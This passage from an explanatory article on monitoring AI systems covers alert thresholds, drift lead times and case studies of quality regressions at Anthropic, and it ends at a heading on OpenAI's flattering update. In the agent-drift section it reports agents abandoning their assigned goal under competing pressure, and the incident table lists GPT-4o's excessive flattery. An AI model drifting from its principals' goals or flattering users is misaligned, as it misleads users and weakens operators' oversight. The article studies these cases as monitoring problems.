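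Small samples are a problem too. In Google's example of a service that gets ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget for a 99.9% promise and sets off a page. (Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, but a 10% failure rate is 100 times the permitted 0.1%.) The shop grades about 42 conversations an hour, so its hourly failure rate has a standard error of 3.4 points. It could set burn-rate alerts on server errors, which it counts for every request, and keep a daily rule for answer quality.

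A budget measures whether a team is keeping its promise, but the promise can allow too many failures. If the shop's assistant fails in 5% of conversations for three weeks and in 25% in the fourth, the average is exactly 10%, so the shop has kept its promise despite serving many customers badly in the last week.

### Boundaries from costs

Operators could also ask what a wrong decision would cost. The simplest rule is to intervene when

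p × L > C

where p is the probability of a failure if nobody acts, L the loss that the failure would cause, and C the cost of intervening. Dividing both sides by L turns this into a boundary: act when p exceeds C/L. Say it costs the shop €2,000 to have its staff answer parcel questions for a few days, and breaking the promise would cost €20,000 in refunds and lost customers. The shop should then intervene once the probability of failure passes 10%. Waiting for certainty would be far too expensive.

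The rule can be joined to the Basel probabilities. Imagine that one bank model in 20 has a true exception rate of 3% and the rest are correct. A supervisor who sees seven exceptions compares how often each kind of model produces seven, and weights the answers by how common each kind is:

(0.05 × 14.9%) / (0.05 × 14.9% + 0.95 × 0.97%) = 45%

| Exceptions | Chance with a correct model | Chance with a 3% model | Probability that this is a 3% model |
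|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7% | 10.9% | 8% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 13.8% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.97% | 14.9% | 45% |
| 8 | 0.30% | 14.0% | 71% |

For the same evidence, the boundary depends on how much acting costs compared with leaving a bad model in place. It lies at six exceptions if acting costs a tenth as much, and at eight if it costs half as much.

The formula depends on assumptions that often fail in practice:

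- The intervention works. If it prevents only half of failures, the rule becomes 0.5 × p × L > C, and the shop's boundary doubles to 20%.
- Somebody can estimate p. The shop would need to know how often a week at 7% led to a week above 10%, and a team that has had two failures in its history can't estimate that with any precision.
- The decision is now or never. Often the operator can grade another 1,000 conversations first, and waiting a day may cost much less than a needless intervention.
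- The person who decides counts the whole loss. If €18,000 of the €20,000 falls on customers and the team counts only its own €2,000, then C/L is 100% and the team will never intervene.

Even rough figures for C and L are useful, though. A team that sets its amber boundary at three standard errors has implicitly decided how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm, and writing the figures down lets other people challenge that decision.

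### Keeping the colour from flickering

If the true failure rate lies on a boundary, sampling noise will keep pushing the displayed rate across it. Suppose the failure rate of the shop's assistant settles at exactly 7%. Each day's sample has a roughly even chance of landing above or below that, so the light will change colour about 15 times a month even though the assistant hasn't changed.

One remedy is to use separate thresholds for entering and leaving a band, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The shop could turn the light amber above 7% and turn it green again only below 6%. With a true rate of 7%, an amber light then has about a 10% chance of returning to green on any day, and the number of colour changes drops to about five a month. Once a real repair brings the failure rate back to 5%, the light usually turns green at the next daily sample,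 because about nine in ten samples fall below 6%.

The gap has to be wide enough to limit how often noise alone changes the light. At the shop, one point is about 1.2 standard errors when the true rate is 7%. A gap of 0.2 points would make little difference, and a gap of three points would keep the light amber long after the assistant had recovered to 5%.

Another remedy is to require a minimum duration before the light turns amber, for example three days in a row above 7%. This nearly eliminates false alarms when the assistant is stable, but it delays real ones. At a true rate of 7.5%, the shop would wait about six days on average instead of one or two, and it would wait three days even if every conversation suddenly failed.

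For this reason, Google advises against minimum durations for alerts on service promises. With a one-hour minimum and a 99.9% promise, a complete outage would use 140% of the month's error budget before the alert went off. The timer also restarts whenever the indicator briefly recovers. In another Google example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and an alert with a ten-minute minimum never goes off, although each burst of errors uses almost 12% of the budget.

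The paired windows in Google's table avoid much of this. The long window shows that the fault has done real damage, and the short window shows that it is still happening. When the errors stop, the five-minute rate soon drops below the limit and ends the alert, whereas the one-hour rate alone would keep it going for up to an hour. A reasonable compromise for the shop is to apply a minimum duration to amber but not to red.

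### A separate colour for missing data

Suppose the program that grades the shop's conversations crashes one night. It has recorded no failures, so a carelessly written dashboard will show a failure rate of 0% and a green light. Another might keep showing yesterday's value. The assistant would look healthy to the operator even though nobody has checked it.

The light should turn grey when there is no basis for showing green, amber or red. DataRobot has three grey states: *disabled* when nobody has switched the monitoring on, *not started* when there is nothing to report yet, and *unknown* when, for example, there have been fewer than 100 predictions to judge drift or accuracy by. Each state calls for a different response. However, if an owner switches drift tracking off, the drift filter in the list of deployments keeps using the last reported status, so a model that nobody has monitored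 for months can still appear among those that pass.

A minimum of 100 graded conversations is too low for the shop's 5% failure rate. For the two-point tolerance to be at least two standard errors, the standard error can't exceed one percentage point, which requires 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² = 475 graded conversations.

Partly missing data can be worse than none, because the missing part is seldom random. Parcel conversations tend to be long. If the grading model times out on all of them, the dashboard will show only the routine questions, and the displayed failure rate will fall from 5% to 3%. A dashboard should therefore display the share of ungraded cases and turn grey when that share is unusually high. A light that stays grey for a day or so should also trigger an alert, since the fault that stopped the data may be the one the operator most needs to know about.

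### Many indicators in one light

Managers often want a single light for the whole system. This light usually shows the worst colour among the indicators. Dataiku's *Concept*, a page on its monitoring product, defines the global status as the most severe of the other statuses.

With many indicators, the worst colour is rarely green. If each of 20 independent indicators leaves green 5% of the time by chance, the probability that all 20 are green is 0.95²⁰ = 36%. The combined light therefore leaves green 64% of the time although nothing is wrong. To get that down to 5%, each indicator would have to leave green only 0.26% of the time, and it would then be slower to detect real faults. (Indicators that rise and fall together raise fewer separate false alarms, so 64% is the figure for full independence.)

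False alarms add up quickly when one status light covers many features. According to DataRobot's *Set up data drift monitoring*, the system tracks 25 features, and by default one important feature above the threshold turns the light red. At the minimum of 100 predictions, a stable numeric feature spread evenly over ten bins has about a 9% chance of exceeding a PSI of 0.15. If all 25 features were like that and independent, at least one would exceed it 91% of the time, and the light would turn red if any of those features were important and yellow otherwise. With 1,000 predictions, these false alarms would practically disappear.

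Averaging has the opposite fault, because it can hide a serious problem. If green counts as 0, amber as 1 and red as 2, then 19 green indicators and one red one average 0.1. That rounds to green, even if the red indicator is the share of refunds that the agent pays to the wrong customer.

Some rules fall in between. Tencent Cloud, for example, turns a component orange if some of its parts have failed and red if the whole service is unavailable. That suits a storage system with interchangeable servers, because the working servers can take over from the failed ones. It doesn't suit the shop's slices, because if the assistant gives wrong answers to everyone who writes in Polish, correct answers in German don't help them.

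The shop could also change the combined light only when several indicators leave green at the same time. With 20 independent indicators, three or more do so by chance only 7.5% of the time. This rule catches a broad decline with few false alarms, but it can miss a severe fault in one place, so it is safe only for statistical boundaries. Breaching a hard limit, such as one on wrongly paid refunds, should still turn the combined light red on its own.

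A count beside the combined light makes the rule for combining lights less important. "17 green, 1 amber, 1 red, 1 grey" takes up hardly more space than a coloured dot, and the operator can see at once that there is something to open. The count also settles where grey belongs in the ranking, which matters because a team can improve its combined light by switching off a troublesome monitor if grey ranks above amber.

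### Pressure to show green

When a light turns red, a team can lose a bonus, miss a launch date or face an unpleasant meeting. Changing the boundary is easier than repairing the system, so the team is under pressure to change it. The best evidence of how such pressure affects reporting comes from software projects, whose managers often report their status as green, amber or red. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed project managers and found bias in 60% of status reports. Optimistic bias was twice as common as pessimistic bias, so roughly 40% of the reports made the project look better than the manager believed it was.

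Those managers chose the colour themselves. On an AI dashboard, software computes it, which makes it harder to lie outright, but people still choose what goes into the computation. In DataRobot, a deployment's owner can raise the drift threshold, reclassify features as less important, or exclude features from the status. There are good reasons for all of these changes. For example, if the shop knows that it will get more questions about gifts in December, an alert about them is a nuisance. But a changed threshold applies to the deployment's entire history, so a month that was red at the time can look green afterwards. Anyone who later investigates a failure therefore needs a record of the colours the operators saw.

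A bank could also make itself look better through its choice of indicator. If it counted fee income in its daily trading result, the extra income would hide some of the losses that its risk model failed to predict. The Basel Committee therefore requires two counts of exceptions for a bank's trading desks, one from actual results and one from the results the bank would have had if its positions had stayed the same overnight, and the larger count applies. Supervisors set the boundaries, so a bank can't move them after a bad year.

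Few AI teams have an outside supervisor to set their boundaries, but they can copy parts of this arrangement. Someone other than the person whose work is being assessed can approve changes, and the dashboard can mark each change on the trend line with its date and reason. Potgieter and colleagues recommend using the same settings for every portfolio, which makes it harder to choose settings that make a particular model look good.

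There are sometimes good reasons to lower a standard. Google suggests relaxing a promise if users would be just as happy with a lower one, and treats this as a product decision that stakeholders have to agree to. The shop might decide, after reading the complaints, that 12% is acceptable in the week before Christmas. It should decide this in November, before anyone knows what colour the light will be that week.

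## How early drift shows before a failure

Suppose the shop has tightened its promise to allow no more than 8% of conversations to go wrong. An alert prevents a breach only if it leaves enough time to repair the assistant before the failure rate exceeds 8%. The time available depends mainly on how the failure rate rises over time.

### Four shapes of change

A *slow slope* appears when, for example, the documents the assistant answers from gradually go out of date. The failure rate passes through 6% and 7% before reaching 8%, so a monitor can detect the rise while the shop is still keeping its promise. Of the four shapes, only this one can be expected to give warning through the overall failure rate.

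A *step* often follows a release. The rate might rise from 5% on Monday to 8% on Tuesday, and nobody could have predicted the rise from Monday's graded conversations. Any warning has to come from something upstream, such as the order database. If the database stops updating on Monday night, an alert on the age of its newest record arrives hours before the first customer gets a wrong answer. The shop can also get an earlier warning by giving a new model version to 5% of customers first. However, a three-point rise equals three standard errors only after 475 graded conversations, which takes nearly ten days at 50 a day, so the shop should grade more of those customers' conversations than usual.

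An *intermittent fault* comes and goes. Suppose the order lookup stalls for half an hour every fourth day, and half of all conversations fail while it lasts. The daily trend line will hardly show this, because the failure rate is 5.9% on a bad day and averages 5.2% over the long run. During the stall, though, about ten of the 21 graded conversations fail instead of one. Each burst of failures has already harmed customers by the time anyone sees it. But if the bursts become more frequent, that is an early warning of a breach, which would take more than three bursts a day.

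A fault confined to one slice can be severe and still leave the overall rate within its limit. If 2% of customers write in Polish and their failure rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the overall rate rises to 5.9% and stays there. The moving average from the earlier example, with its control limit of 5.69%, would take about a week to signal. A separate chart of the Polish conversations would show ten failures among 20 on the first day. Customers writing in Polish are already affected by then, so the chart gives early warning only for other customers, and only if the fault is spreading, for example because the supplier is updating its servers one group at a time.

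### How much time a slope leaves

Say the true failure rate rises by 0.2 points a day from 5%. It reaches 8% on day 15. The moving average lags behind the climb, and its expected value crosses 5.69% on day 7, when the true rate is already 6.4%. The lead time is eight days. If a repair takes five, the shop has three to spare. (Noise will often shift the signal by a day or so in either direction.)

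A moving average with weight λ on the newest value eventually trails a steady climb by (1 − λ)/λ days, which is four days for λ = 0.2. For slow climbs this gives a handy approximation:

lead time ≈ (failure limit − control limit)/slope − (1 − λ)/λ

For the example it is (8 − 5.69)/0.2 − 4, or 7.6 days. Here are the exact expected values for other slopes:

| Rise per day | Signal | True rate reaches 8% | Lead time | After a five-day repair |
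|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | Day 18 | Day 60 | 42 days | 37 days to spare |
| 0.1 points | Day 11 | Day 30 | 19 days | 14 days to spare |
| 0.2 points | Day 7 | Day 15 | 8 days | 3 days to spare |
| 0.5 points | Day 4 | Day 6 | 2 days | 3 days too late |
| 1 point | Day 3 | Day 3 | None | 5 days too late |

A step straight to 8% leaves no lead time either. The moving average would be expected to signal on day 2, after the breach.

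The table also shows that when drift is 0.5 points a day, a faster repair, such as going back to last week's prompt within the hour, would help far more than a better detector. Even a monitor that signalled on the first day would leave only five days, which is exactly how long the current repair takes.

### Why a projected crossing date is so uncertain

An operator who sees the line climbing will want to know when it will reach the limit. The obvious method is to fit a straight line to the recent values and extend it. With one value a day for n days, the standard error of the fitted slope is

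σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

where σ is the noise in a single day's value, 0.69 points at the shop. For seven days the square root is 5.3 and the standard error is 0.13 points a day, more than half the slope itself. The next table assumes that the fitted line happens to be exactly right, at 0.2 points a day from 5%, and shows what else the data would be compatible with:

| Days of data | 95% range for the slope | 95% range for the day the rate reaches 8% |
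|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.23 to 0.63 | Day 7 to never |
| 7 | −0.06 to 0.46 | Day 9 to never |
| 10 | 0.05 to 0.35 | Day 11 to day 43 |
| 14 | 0.11 to 0.29 | Day 13 to day 22 |

On day 7, when the moving average signals, the operator can't be sure the rate is rising. By day 14, the range of estimated dates for reaching the limit is narrow enough to plan with, but the limit is only one day away. Grading 4,000 conversations a day instead of 1,000 would narrow the day 7 estimate to between day 11 and day 35.

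These ranges still assume that the climb continues in a straight line, but a strike may end, or a fault may spread faster each day. Operators also tend to fit a line just after a few bad days, which makes the slope look steeper than it is. A dashboard that prints "limit reached in 8 days" should print the range beside it. The shop should start investigating when the alert arrives rather than schedule its work around the predicted date.

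### What happened to models that people followed over time

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data, let it age for a random number of days, and divided its new mean squared error by its error at training. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although the paper doesn't state how large a rise in error counted.

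Some of the models worsened gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, even though Vela and colleagues had picked datasets without abrupt changes. One neural network started to degrade after a year, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. A drift detector that monitors only the data could not have distinguished the two. For some models, the typical error hardly rose but the gap between good and bad cases widened, which a chart of the median would have missed. These results come from simulated deployments on historical data, and the models were small ones that predicted numbers, very different from today's language models.

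A drift alarm can also occur without a measured fall in performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group through a model that looks for 14 findings. A drift test on the images and the model's outputs raised an alarm during the first wave of COVID, with some delay. The model's AUC, here the chance that it scores a patient with a finding above one without, stayed stable throughout, so there was no lead time to measure.

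That could make the alarm a false one, but the performance figure could also miss problems. COVID was not among the 14 findings, so the model could overlook it without lowering its score. Software had also extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that step too. Kore and colleagues therefore recommend re-testing the model when such an alarm goes off. Their test also needed a lot of data. When they added extra male patients to the sample, the test failed to detect the change with 500 images, and with 4,000 it needed a 40% increase to detect it. A small clinic might wait months for that many X-rays.

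In clinical prediction, the probabilities often go wrong before the ranking does. A model can still rank the sickest patients highest when the outcome no longer occurs in 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites an older example, EuroSCORE, which predicts short-term mortality after heart surgery. In the most detailed recent account, *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models.

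| System | AUC: before launch, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods | Usual wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C, diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D, 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

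A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, if nothing else is wrong, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 83%, and a predicted risk of 10% to an actual risk of 17%. In systems A and B, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the AUC was still within its margin of error. System D is the exception, with the largest early fall in AUC of the four.

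Checking calibration still requires outcomes, which take up to eight weeks to arrive. Missing inputs and late data are visible immediately, and Kopanitsa reports that they rose before calibration worsened or at the same time. In systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory values and unfinished documentation. These missing inputs tracked the decline in calibration much more closely than changes in patient demographics did.

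"Before or at the same time" is a weak basis for promising a warning, and Kopanitsa gives no lead time in days. The main analysis uses monthly values, which would hide a lead of a week or two. Two lines that both rise for two years will correlate even if neither affects the other, though the pooled analysis reduces this problem by including time as a factor. Still, counting missing inputs takes so little effort that a team hardly needs stronger evidence to start.

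A model's predicted probabilities can also become inaccurate in survey data while its ranking of cases barely changes. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 2016 to predict which American adults had lost six or more teeth, and tested it unchanged every two years until 2024. The AUC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. The ratio of actual to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, because tooth loss became rarer and the model kept predicting the old level.

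The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), was 0.094 in 2016, 0.085 in 2020 and 0.090 in 2024. It worsened after 2020 but was still better in 2024 than in 2016, partly because rare outcomes are easier to score well on. An operator who compared only the 2016 and 2024 scores would have concluded that the model had improved, although by 2024 it overestimated the number of cases by about a quarter.

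### Drift within a single agent run

An agent can also drift within a single task. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps. On the longer tasks, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In a separate test, agents had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links (the paper's text gives eight, but its table shows seven). With 16 links, the best model succeeded in only a third of attempts. The models were old and some were small, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. A few of Mittal's projections also don't match the stated formula. One gives 0.61 to the power of eight as 42%, when it is about 2%.

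A monitor can give early warning only if failing runs look different early on. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models do research tasks on the web and state their confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities got above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures didn't help.

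If the scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, these values mean that a monitor that wrongly stops 5% of good runs would catch about 10% of bad ones at halftime and 43% at the end. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker detection at halftime to the agents' changes of direction. On one benchmark the agents abandoned a line of search 8.5 times per run on average, so their confidence at halftime often concerned a path they later dropped. Restarting runs that finished with low confidence worked better than interrupting runs midway.

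*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is more encouraging about early warning. In the failed runs it analysed, the error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of these runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it, so about 63% of failures had an unused warning in the log. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents never noticed their mistake in 38.5% of the runs it examined and carried on regardless in 72.6%.

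These results are compatible with the low AUC at halftime because a contradiction in the log and the agent's own confidence are different signals. For example, a refund agent may be 95% confident about an order number that its last lookup failed to find. But the 72% comes only from failed runs. Successful runs may also contain contradictory evidence, and unless we know how often they do, we can't work out how many of them a monitor that flags contradictions would interrupt.

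Agents can also drift from their goal. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of this *goal drift*, found a tendency towards it in every agent tested when tasks were long and the environment pushed towards a competing goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents mostly kept to their goal under such pressure in a simulated trading job, but often drifted when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already strayed. A shop that passes difficult conversations from a cheap model to an expensive one should therefore chart those conversations separately.

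There is much less evidence about drift over months of use. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions and a fall in task success from 87% to 51%. These numbers come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they can't serve as thresholds for a real system.

### Do systems slow down before they tip?

Some researchers hope for a warning even before the average moves. Marten Scheffer and colleagues made the best-known case for it in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), with examples such as lakes, the climate and financial markets. A stable system returns to normal after a disturbance. If conditions slowly push it towards a tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly, which is called *critical slowing down*. In the simplest model,

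x_(t+1) = φx_t + ε_t

where x is the distance from the normal level, φ the share of a disturbance that is left a day later, and ε a random push with variance σ². The correlation between one day and the next (the autocorrelation) is φ, and the variance of x is σ²/(1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance quadruples although the average hasn't changed.

Early warning only works if something pulls the system back to normal and that pull weakens gradually. This may happen in a server nearing overload, where a queue takes longer to clear after each burst as traffic approaches capacity. A failure caused by a bad prompt edit gives no such warning, because nothing weakens beforehand. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed in 2010 that some ecological models also shift abruptly without warning. Carl Boettiger and Hastings added in 2012 that researchers who look only at systems that collapsed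 will find apparent warnings even where the collapse was pure chance.

At the shop, sampling noise would hide the signal. Suppose the daily random push is 0.2 points, sampling noise is 0.69 points, and φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The measured standard deviation then goes from 0.73 to 0.83 points and the measured autocorrelation from 0.05 to 0.28. An autocorrelation estimated from 30 days has a standard error of about 0.18, too large to detect that rise reliably. Sampling noise also grows with the failure rate, from 0.69 points at 5% to 0.86 at 8%, so higher variance might only reflect a rise the trend line already shows.

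None of the studies of ageing models described above tests the idea on an AI system. Vela and colleagues come closest, since they recommend treating models as dynamic systems and plot how the models move between clusters of states. But each point in those plots is a newly trained model, and a deployed model that nobody retrains has no such movement to slow down. The idea is worth testing on response times and queues, but there is no good reason yet to use it on a chart of answer quality.

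### Judging warnings that somebody acted on

Suppose the shop gets 20 warnings in a year, and ten of them would have led to a breach if nobody had acted. The team repairs the fault in time in eight of those ten cases, so the log shows 20 warnings and two breaches. It then looks as if 90% of the warnings were false alarms, when only 50% were. The more breaches the team prevents, the less accurate the monitor appears, and a manager who trusts the log will loosen the thresholds.

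Repairs that prevent breaches also distort the monitor's detection rate and lead times. Suppose the monitor warns of ten developing breaches and operators prevent eight of them. If three more breaches come without warning, the monitor will appear to have caught two out of five, although it caught ten out of 13. The recorded lead times will also be too short, because the remaining breaches mostly developed too fast to repair.

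Hospitals have the same problem. Kopanitsa points out that when an early warning score leads to earlier treatment, it changes the outcome that auditors later use to judge the score. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* makes a similar point about a model for diagnosing heart attacks. Kopanitsa suggests relying more on signals that exist before anyone intervenes, such as missing inputs, but concedes that this doesn't solve the causal problem.

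Unlike doctors, AI teams can keep the unrepaired system for comparison. After going back to the old prompt, the shop can keep running the faulty version on new messages without sending its answers to anyone, and grade a sample. If the faulty version's failure rate later passes 8%, the warning was right, but if it settles at 6%, the shop would have kept its promise without the repair. This works well for single answers. In longer conversations, the customer reacts to what the assistant writes, so the two versions soon face different questions. An agent that issues refunds also needs simulated tools so that it doesn't pay each one twice.

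Where such a copy is impossible, the team could leave a random share of minor warnings unaddressed. This gives an unbiased but very imprecise estimate. If the shop ignores four of its 20 warnings and two lead to a breach, the 95% range for the true share of ignored warnings that lead to a breach is 7% to 93%. A new monitor can instead run for a few months with its alerts going to a log that operators don't read, though they will still repair faults they notice in other ways. Planting known faults in a test copy measures the detection delay directly, but it can't show how often such faults occur in real use.

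The easiest way to test the alerts is to record, for each one, whether the investigation found a real fault. But people who look for a fault tend to find one, so the shop should also have them investigate some randomly chosen quiet days, without telling them which days had alerts. If they find faults behind 12 of 20 alerts but on only one of ten quiet days, the alerts are informative. If they find faults on six of the ten, the alerts do no better than picking days at random.

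## Quality drops that AI companies' monitoring missed

On 16 June 2026, at 17:23 UTC, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the error rate reached about 10%. *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), Anthropic's public log of the incident, records the first notice six minutes later, at 17:29. However, when the company's models kept responding but the quality of their answers dropped, Anthropic took weeks to find the cause.

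Anthropic and OpenAI have described three such episodes in detail. They involve seven faults:

| Fault | Live from | Traffic affected | Fix or withdrawal | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September | 30 |
| Anthropic: stray foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September | 8 |
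| Anthropic: likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default | 7 April | 34 |
| Anthropic: reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | Claude Code sessions resumed after an hour's pause | 10 April | 15 |
| Anthropic: limit on answer length | 16 April 2026 | Claude Code | 20 April | 4 |
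| OpenAI: excessive flattery | 24 April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 28 April | 4 |

The companies give a share of traffic only for the routing error.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some short Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server would probably stay on it, and the problem affected some users much more than others. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18%.

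The stray characters came from a wrong setting on one type of chip. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting.

Engineers had already dealt with dropped tokens in December 2024, when they added a workaround for a bug that sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. In August they believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

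Anthropic didn't catch the degradation through its benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers or first release to a small group. The company thinks one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which then don't show in the final score. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't reported.

Users had been complaining since early August, but their complaints at first looked like the usual ones. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two of these bugs as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic added that one of the two had also affected Opus 3.

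Anthropic then built evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The last change matters most for routing errors, because a benchmark that runs only on correctly configured servers can't detect misrouted requests.

### How a faulty share disappears in the average

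Anthropic hasn't published failure rates, so suppose that misrouted requests fail 25% of the time instead of 5%. If a share f of the traffic goes to the wrong servers,

overall failure rate = 5% + f × 20 points

At 0.8% of traffic the overall rate is 5.16%, and at 16% it is 8.2%. To detect such a rise, a team can compare a group of graded requests from before the change with an equally large group from after it. A test at the 5% level that finds the rise 80% of the time needs

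n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 standard errors limit false alarms, and the further 0.84 raise the chance of detection from 50 to 80%.

| Compared with the 5% baseline | Failure rate | Requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 5.16% | 296,000 |
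| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 8.2% | 940 |
| The faulty server pool alone | 25% | 46 |

The online shop from the earlier examples grades 1,000 conversations a day, so collecting 296,000 would take most of a year. Looking at the faulty pool alone helps even without extra grading. About eight of every 1,000 randomly chosen conversations come from that pool, so the shop would have the 46 it needs in six days. Sampling equally from every pool would be faster still. With 20 pools, the shop would need a stricter test on each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but that raises the number needed only from 46 to 88 per pool, or 1,760 in all.

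Because sticky routing keeps sending a user to the same servers, the shop could also look for faults by counting failures per user. Suppose every user sends 20 requests. A user on normal servers has five or more failures 0.26% of the time, and a user stuck on faulty ones 58% of the time. If 0.8% of users are stuck, the share of users with five or more failures nearly triples, from 0.26% to 0.72%, while the overall failure rate rises by only a thirtieth. However, the shop would have to grade whole histories instead of single conversations.

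All of this requires the log to record the server pool. The shop rents its model and usually can't see which of the supplier's servers handled a request, but it could still compare suppliers. A customer who used Sonnet 4 through both Anthropic and Amazon in late August 2025 could have used Amazon's responses as a nearly healthy comparison group.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the next episode, a month of complaints, to three changes in the product around the models rather than to the models themselves.

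Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency", and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and most of them never changed the setting, even after Anthropic made it easier to find. The internal evaluations did show the drop, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would bother users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nevertheless lists this change among those that the evaluations failed to catch.

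The reasoning was deleted because of a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took over a week.

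This bug probably affected a routine operational metric, the share of already processed text that the servers reuse. Each deletion prevented that reuse, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits early. The share should have dropped within a day on a chart that separated sessions that had been idle from those that hadn't. Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone had such a chart.

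The length limit was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no harm. After complaints prompted an investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop of that size is hard to detect. If it means three percentage points from a pass rate of 60%, the formula above gives about 4,200 runs per version, though fewer are needed if both versions attempt the same tasks. MarginLab's public tracker, at 50 runs a day, made far too few runs to detect the drop in the four days the instruction was live. Testing many prompt lines separately also makes false alarms more likely. Scores on the same evaluation fell for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation here, but Anthropic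 doesn't report how many runs it made or how many evaluations it tried.

The three changes overlapped and hit different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, measured how the agent behaved. According to InfoQ, she analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first towards editing it straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her audit, and she chose what to measure after the trouble had begun, which is much easier than choosing it beforehand.

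Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as the public, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a trial period and gradual release for changes that might lower quality.

### OpenAI's flattering update

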